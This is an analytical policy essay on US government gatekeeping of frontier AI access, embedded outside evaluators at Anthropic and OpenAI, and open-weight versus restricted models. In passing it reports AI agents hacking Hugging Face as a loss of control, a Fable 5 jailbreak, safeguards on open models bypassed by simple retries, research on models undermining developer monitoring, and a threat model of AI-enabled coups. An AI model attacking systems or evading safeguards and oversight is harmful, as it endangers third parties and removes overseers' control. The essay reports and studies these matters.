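Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5, three days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter was an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

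The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company claimed other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side was right.

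Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, but it argued that this directive didn't meet that standard. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the government can legitimately recall dangerous models, but called the way it had done so "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

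The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a selected group of organisations to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that in his 30 June letter Lutnick relied on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on release procedures for current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

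That condition gives the government influence over later decisions that are formally voluntary. If an official objects to one recipient, Anthropic has to weigh that recipient's access against the risk of losing its whole foreign market again. Insurance Journal (2026) argued that the administration had in effect created the licensing regime its own order disclaimed.

A nationality rule is also a poor test of who is dangerous. It would exclude the exiled reporter because of her passport but admit an American who sells exploits. A spyware-research laboratory with one foreign employee would have to keep that colleague away from the model in order to use it. Allied governments faced the same obstacle. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends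 mixed signals* (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over who decides

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. This is the clearest public statement from a developer that officials caused it to limit a release.

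It leaves open whether the government approved the partners or merely learned their names. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites an unnamed source who said the partners needed government approval. She also quotes a memo, obtained by *The Information*, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that OpenAI didn't want this to become the long-term arrangement. The leaked memo is better evidence than the unnamed source, but OpenAI declined to comment on the White House's request.

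In July, CNBC reported that the arrangement was becoming permanent. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases under Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, and that a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals.

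The order provides for a clearinghouse only to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It gives the clearinghouse no power to choose who uses a model. If CNBC's source is right, Gold Eagle has gone well beyond its published purpose. Quartz (2026) repeated the claim but relied on CNBC, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, that any testing or meetings are voluntary, and that companies alone decide the timing and scope. This is hard to reconcile with the June directive, which was compulsory. It fits the GPT-5.6 launch better because OpenAI agreed to the limits, although it did so two weeks after the government had shown with Anthropic what it could do to a company's products.

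A rejected applicant would have trouble holding anyone responsible, because the White House can attribute the decision to the developer, which can say it followed a government request. The First Amendment doesn't bind the developer, but it limits what officials may make a developer do. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a case about New York's financial regulator and the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf. A rejected newspaper would need evidence of coercion, though, and a phone call between an official and a developer may leave none.

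### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework that developers and the government would follow. They met the deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. An official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

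Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from people who attended or heard about White House briefings on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reports from these sources that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the government's 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. The sources couldn't say who the trusted partners would be, or whether a foreign government could become one.

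The framework reportedly does not restrict open-weight models once they are public. If so, the exiled reporter could still use one on her own computer to sort her leaked documents, whatever the government thought of her. The lack of a single responsible office would hurt an applicant more, because she wouldn't know where to apply or whom to ask about a refusal.

On 8 September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown the framework to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that secrecy helps the largest companies, which can prepare for rules that their competitors haven't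 read.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Attackers could use a published test to identify which models are worth stealing, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Publishing a list of the types of organisation that may become trusted partners, with the conditions for each, would give an attacker almost no help.

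The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. He asked which models it covered, who had access to the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. On 3 December Trump's AI task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. They agreed on dates for hiring external auditors and for board meetings on compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The reported milestones didn't include publishing the framework or naming the trusted partners.

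### Who the trusted partners are

By September, companies were competing to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. There is little public information about each group with early access.

| Group | What is public about the members | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 users from 26 June | All from the US, including companies and government agencies | The Commerce Department authorised the group |
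| GPT-5.6 preview, June | About 20 organisations, which OpenAI didn't name | OpenAI told the government who they were, and unnamed sources say the government approved them |
| Mythos 5.1 users, September | A group of US organisations | Anthropic, which was coordinating wider access with the government |
| Trusted partners under the August framework | Nothing | Developers and the government jointly, according to the order |

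The Stack attributes the figure of 20 organisations for GPT-5.6 to Bloomberg. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an AI newsletter article, also gives around 20 and describes the organisations as government-approved.

No court, legislature, news organisation or civil-society group is publicly known to be a trusted partner, though some could be, since even most of the companies are unnamed. This secrecy is a problem because critics can't point out who is missing from a list that neither the government nor the developers will publish. They could do so with Glasswing because Anthropic published the names of at least some of the members it chose.

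The Executive Brief's *Trump's AI Order lets government pick which tech winners get early access* describes concern among policy experts that the order gives the administration wide discretion over which companies benefit. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, argues that developers have reasons to cooperate, since early government access could bring them contracts and an advantage over their rivals. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone. A developer that has just lost a government contract or faced an export ban is in no position to insist on including a newspaper the president dislikes.

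There is no evidence that officials have vetoed a critic's application for early access, and the public record doesn't show that any critic has applied. But the White House took press passes from three news organisations in September, when the framework was in use or about to be. Exclusion from a secret programme would be harder to contest than the loss of a pass, because a newsroom that was never invited wouldn't know it had been passed over and would have no decision to appeal.

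### The request about Britain's testing institute

The same secrecy affects bodies that test models for other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has examined leading models before release since 2023, under voluntary agreements with developers. In late September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The Greek news site enikos.gr, which relayed the report, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

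Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior US official. The official defended the policy, saying that the developers were American and that the government wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models. Anonymous officials rarely justify a request that was never made, so the report is probably right that the government made one.

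Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that the institute didn't have the model. He added that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. If OpenAI received the request in time, it therefore hadn't stopped all early testing.

A delay of a few weeks may be tolerable if American officials use it to repair American systems, but an open-ended delay is harder to justify. The British committee can question de Zoete, but he can't tell it about risks in a model his staff haven't seen. A US decision about early access can therefore reduce what another country's legislature can find out, even though that legislature never asked for access.

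Chatham House also warned in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes would leave the United States less prepared for a cross-border crisis. The warning concerned the June directive and came before the reported request, but the argument applies to both. Two institutes testing a model separately are more likely to find a serious flaw than one alone, particularly an understaffed one.

### CAISSI and the White House

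The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the American counterpart to AISI, is very short of staff. It is a division of the Commerce Department and used to be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has a few dozen technical employees and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The administration hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has filled in since.

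In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The story relies on two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about CAISSI. It is easier to confirm that CAISSI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing. Members of Congress had begun asking about the missing reports in August.

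Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that closer contact with the president might bring CAISSI more prominence and money. Both could happen. CAISSI was never fully independent, since the Commerce Secretary answers to the president. But formal reporting usually leaves records of who asked for what, which a congressional committee or a court can later demand, while an informal arrangement may not. So far nobody has produced an example of the White House altering a finding.

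Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and officials need only consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the benchmark and the voluntary framework. Trump has also put his director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argues that treating model safety as a security matter favours secrecy over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

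The halt in publishing may matter more to accountability institutions than the reporting line. Most courts and newspapers don't need to run their own tests of a dangerous model if a competent public body publishes its results. A judge could cite those results, and a reporter could compare them with the developer's claims. When publication stops, outsiders have a stronger reason to ask for privileged access.

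### The case for government selection

The administration has a reasonable argument for taking part in these decisions. Early access for trusted partners, as in Project Glasswing, lets defenders start fixing security flaws before criminals get the same model.

A developer choosing alone may not pick the recipients who need access most, because it will tend to favour large customers and makers of widely used software. Rural hospitals and community banks, which the order names, bring in little money. The government may also have intelligence it can't share with a developer about which systems foreign hackers are attacking. The Congressional Research Service expects early review to help officials notice vulnerabilities and routes to abuse sooner. It also warns that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short, and that federal files on unreleased models could attract hackers.

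Keeping these capabilities from adversaries is a weaker reason for a long delay. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules and that the United States could lose the AI race by slowing itself down. A head start of a few weeks can still help someone repair software, but it can't keep a capability from a foreign government for long.

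Neither aim requires the government to judge a newspaper or a human-rights group. To protect hospitals, officials can publish a rule that puts them first in the queue. They can also set security conditions for every recipient, such as using a physical login key, and let someone else decide whether a particular applicant meets them. The government needs more influence when an applicant wants a model that will write working exploits. Even then, it could raise a specific, reasoned objection and leave the decision to an independent intermediary.

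### Published powers in the EU

RUSI compares the American order with the EU's AI Act, which shows that a government can get access to powerful models under public rules. It concludes that government access is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate. RUSI is worried because the American order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government sees first, so outsiders can't read the criteria.

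Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check whether the provider is complying with the law when the documents aren't enough to show this. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and may require access through the provider's ordinary interface, the source code or other means.

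Each demand from the Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines. The fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can take the Commission to the EU's courts. In June, Anthropic received a letter that cited national security but gave no details, and Anthropic had to comply that evening.

The two articles give the regulator and its experts access, so a reporter or an appeal court gets nothing from them directly. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover one that a developer offers only to American organisations. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access voluntarily because it can punish them for what it finds.

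The Commission still picks the experts, so publishing the law doesn't make it impartial either. But a rejected expert, a provider or a member of the European Parliament can compare its choice with the written rules and object. RUSI would ask the same of any access scheme: who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how someone who loses out can challenge the decision. For the American scheme, the public evidence up to early December covers only who sets the tiers, and the White House and the developers give different accounts of that.

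## Evaluators chosen by the companies they examine, September to December 2026

AI developers were choosing their own outside evaluators while US officials were influencing who could use new models early. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a company's offices and systems. Anthropic pledged to give them about the same access as an employee. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

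The promises came after a serious break-in in July, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed an investigation by one researcher from Redwood Research and two from METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

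Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before a model's release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally. Others depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo's point about timing is sound, though it was trying to become an embedded evaluator and so stood to gain from the argument.

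### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

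Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without Anthropic's approval, though those in the middle tier get less access. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, but less reason to control what SecureBio says about the report's accuracy.

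In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey it relied on. Despite this criticism, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later. METR acknowledges in *Featured Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but it could still lose the access its work depends on.

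Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or tell them to leave. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, also points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

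### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the September White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Most of the work concerns alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend. Some of it uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. METR will examine a reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

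| Assessor | What it examines | What it sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, after redaction |
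| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce agreed to six weeks from early December. OpenAI describes the subject of METR's and Goodfire's work but doesn't say how many weeks it will take.

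Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce isn't accepting payment and that OpenAI provides only computing, equipment and a workspace. ITPro and Mother Jones don't report whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire. The AI newsletter thezvi describes Goodfire's role as looking much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

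OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers could then see that evidence was missing but couldn't judge how damaging it was.

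Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This removes much of the public benefit of embedding evaluators, because Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise from internal use. But Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

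### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, describes some of the differences. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks access to employees matters because they can point out what an outsider has overlooked.

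METR also got a narrower task than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope. thezvi observes that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

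Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, which all three deny. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but either way, OpenAI's remaining employees have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor, even one they have permission to speak to.

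OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. It is partly right about standards. None is generally accepted for embedded work, but Transluce will report its conditions using AEF-1, an existing set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Apollo published its own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September, and two weeks later METR proposed terms that included private interviews with staff. OpenAI therefore had detailed proposals to work from, and a rival had already given METR more access.

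### How deep the access goes

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels for describing what evaluators get:

- **AL1:** Evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. They get minimal information about how the developer built and tested it.
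- **AL2:** They also get limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information.
- **AL3:** They get full access to the model's internals, can train it further, and receive comprehensive information.

The OpenAI agreements don't fit neatly into these levels. Transluce can question models and read their reasoning, which corresponds to AL1, but its access to unpublished tests and safety documents is closer to AL2. Goodfire analyses the models' internals, as in AL3, but it has the least independent role of the four. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, so even employee-level access to documents and systems doesn't necessarily amount to AL3.

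The assessors have more time than outside evaluators used to get. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Transluce has six weeks, which is enough time to repeat a test that went wrong or design a new one.

Under the EU's code of practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the code doesn't specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues match these to three levels of access, AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a company could satisfy the code by letting evaluators do little more than question the model. The levels measure only the depth of access, so an evaluator with AL3 access could still need the company's permission to publish.

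Deeper access also increases the risk of misuse and leaks. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely but recommend temporary accounts, records of what each evaluator opens, and access only to what the task requires. They also warn that evaluators who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has a legitimate reason to protect some technical details, though this doesn't justify hiding how it responded to an accident.

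### What happened when auditors had the same conflict

Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed a year later, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts for years.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors, instead of managers, now hires a listed company's auditor and sets the fee. The partner who leads the audit must hand over after five years, and the auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. The European Union later went further by requiring most listed companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years.

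There is some evidence that independent committees protect auditors. Carcello and Neal (2003) found that among American companies whose auditors had warned that the business might fail, those with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards. This is a correlation from before the Act, and companies with independent committees may have been better run in other ways.

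The results on rotation are mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China corrected companies' accounts more often in a partner's final year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. One explanation is that the departing partner knew someone would soon check the work. But Cameran and colleagues (2015) studied Italy, which has long required companies to change audit firms, and found that audit quality was lower in the first three years after a change than later, probably because the new firm was still learning the company's business.

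Outside inspection has better support. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some of them in countries that refused to let the American inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection reported serious weaknesses more often than the others, and warned more often that a client might fail. Inspection hasn't solved the problem, though. The board's staff found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, although they choose many audits because they are riskier.

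The strongest evidence on letting companies pick their examiners comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories, which normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the factories' choice of auditor. Measuring pollution is also simpler than judging an AI company's safety.

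OpenAI already has something like an audit committee, since Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee. But OpenAI itself approves the staff Transluce sends. Letting the committee choose the assessors would be a modest improvement, and having an outside body with its own funding assign them would be a larger one. Rotating assessors is less urgent because the agreements are so short. But short agreements also give Transluce and METR a reason not to annoy OpenAI, since Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027 and METR is still negotiating its second one. A fixed term of several years without renewal would reduce that pressure.

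In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes requiring every leading developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk reports. Governments and the industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding. Developers could no longer skip the review, but they would apparently still choose the reviewer.

### What courts and reporters can do without consent

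An embedded evaluator needs the company's consent at every stage. OpenAI can refuse a document or let an agreement expire, and Transluce can do little more than tell the public. A court, however, can order disclosure. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In such a lawsuit, the state can seek relevant internal messages and question employees under oath, whether or not OpenAI has approved them in advance. The judge can also appoint a technical expert, whose access would come from a court order and wouldn't depend on OpenAI renewing it.

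But a lawsuit is slow and covers only what is relevant to the claims. A protective order may also keep much of what the state obtains confidential, as with the source-code rooms that courts use in patent cases. An evaluator already inside the company could notice a problem before anyone knew enough to sue over it.

A reporter can't compel anyone but can publish without the company's permission. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic then announced that it had no veto over METR's findings. The story may not have caused the change, since a person quoted by Reuters said the negotiations were already moving that way. But the public learned from it what the companies had asked for, which a reviewer still negotiating might have hesitated to disclose.

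Reporters usually know less than an embedded evaluator and depend on employees who are willing to talk, so a newspaper might want to accept an evaluator's terms to see more. Under terms like Transluce's, the newspaper would have to show OpenAI its article before publication and leave out its results on internal models. Apollo's right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work would be worth asking for, but it wouldn't make up for giving OpenAI that much control over a story.

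## Weighing the added risk against the danger of hand-picked overseers

Looser terms for outsiders would let in more critics, but also a few more impostors and thieves. Most people who have thought about this trade-off want either to equip many institutions, to confine the most dangerous capabilities to a few, or to rely on open-weight models and avoid gatekeepers altogether.

### Equipping many institutions

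*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends sharing AI capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has them alone. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could do much of that work without refusing. If it also surpasses human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, a few leaders with sole access to the best systems could overpower everyone else.

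This argument is strongest when courts, parliaments and journalists use AI for analysis. A ministry with a powerful model could produce 500 pages of justification for a new policy in an afternoon, and a parliamentary committee with a much weaker model couldn't check them before the vote. Equal access would help the committee do so, even if nobody plots a coup.

The argument is weaker for attack tools. Owning an exploit-writing model doesn't make a court safer from a government's hackers, because attacking other computers doesn't fix the flaws in the court's own software. A laboratory that investigates spyware can get those flaws fixed by finding and reporting them, without the court having the model. Each new holder also gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

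Giving an institution privileged AI access also doesn't guarantee that it will resist abuses of power. Loyalists may already run it, and a court that uncovers an abuse still needs officials to obey its ruling.

### Confining dangerous capabilities to a few

Toh and Jain argue nearly the opposite, that the more capable and autonomous a system is, the fewer people should have it. They would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, possible consequences in its field, and intended use and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a dangerous model into the open tier by calling it educational. Students and the public would get small open models, while only vetted organisations would reach the top tier, where the operator would log everything they did.

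The best reason to restrict access is that a developer can then revoke it. A developer that admits a spyware vendor by mistake can close the account, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Safety tests of the original weights don't solve this, because they reveal little about copies that people later modify.

Toh and Jain want an independent body to certify the tiers because they consider developers' own ratings fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow. Even with certification, logging everything in the top tier would expose reporters' sources.

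The main objection is that limits imposed for security can later serve other purposes. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects the US government to use its control over frontier models as bargaining power, much as it has threatened to withhold intelligence to break deadlocks in trade talks. An intelligence agency might also want to delay a model's release so it can exploit software flaws before anyone repairs them. This is a forecast, and it mainly concerns countries and companies, not newspapers. But the June order against Anthropic showed how much power the government already has. It led to a worldwide suspension that, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026), made people doubt the reliability of American AI infrastructure.

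Refusing access has drawbacks even when nobody abuses the power to refuse. Kembery and Reed warn that overly strict policies could delay safety research and leave fewer people making decisions about advanced AI.

### Relying on open-weight models

Nobody needs approval to use an open-weight model. In *Unbundling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma credit openness with making independent oversight possible. Britain's AI Security Institute also acknowledges practical benefits, since users can run the model privately and the developer can't later change or withdraw their copy. These benefits would help the exiled reporter more than any appeal procedure.

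The Chinese developer Z.ai made a similar argument when it announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that it wanted smaller security teams to have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving a few closed-model companies in control of them. A four-person lab that investigates spyware is one such team. But Z.ai briefly restricted access too. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it withheld the weights for two weeks of safety work and gave only selected security partners access. Anyone who relies on open-weight models therefore still depends on developers choosing to publish the next one.

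The obvious objection is that criminals get the same model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model, but the British institute also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. When a model refused a task, a few more attempts were enough to get it to comply.

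Defenders benefit too. Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His point is persuasive for hospitals, but once the gang has a model, it isn't a reason to keep that model from a laboratory.

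Open weights also give overseers only part of what they need. Nobel and colleagues distinguish a model's weights from other components, including its training data, its source code and the records of how the company operates it. A company can publish the weights and keep the rest secret, including the records an appeal court would want.

### How long open models take to catch up

Whether to restrict a capability or spread it matters less if everyone will have it soon. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

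AISI tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed model that each one matched. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it used fewer of these simulations.

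The estimate covers only cybersecurity, not biology, persuasion or any other field. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also warned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would match the unusually large improvements that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

Open models can also lag much further behind on the hardest work than they do on average. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint test of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model (CAISI (2026)). The test included developing complete exploits for known flaws. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't manage the hardest levels. An open model may therefore be good enough for a laboratory that only wants to take spyware apart but not for one that has to rebuild a difficult attack.

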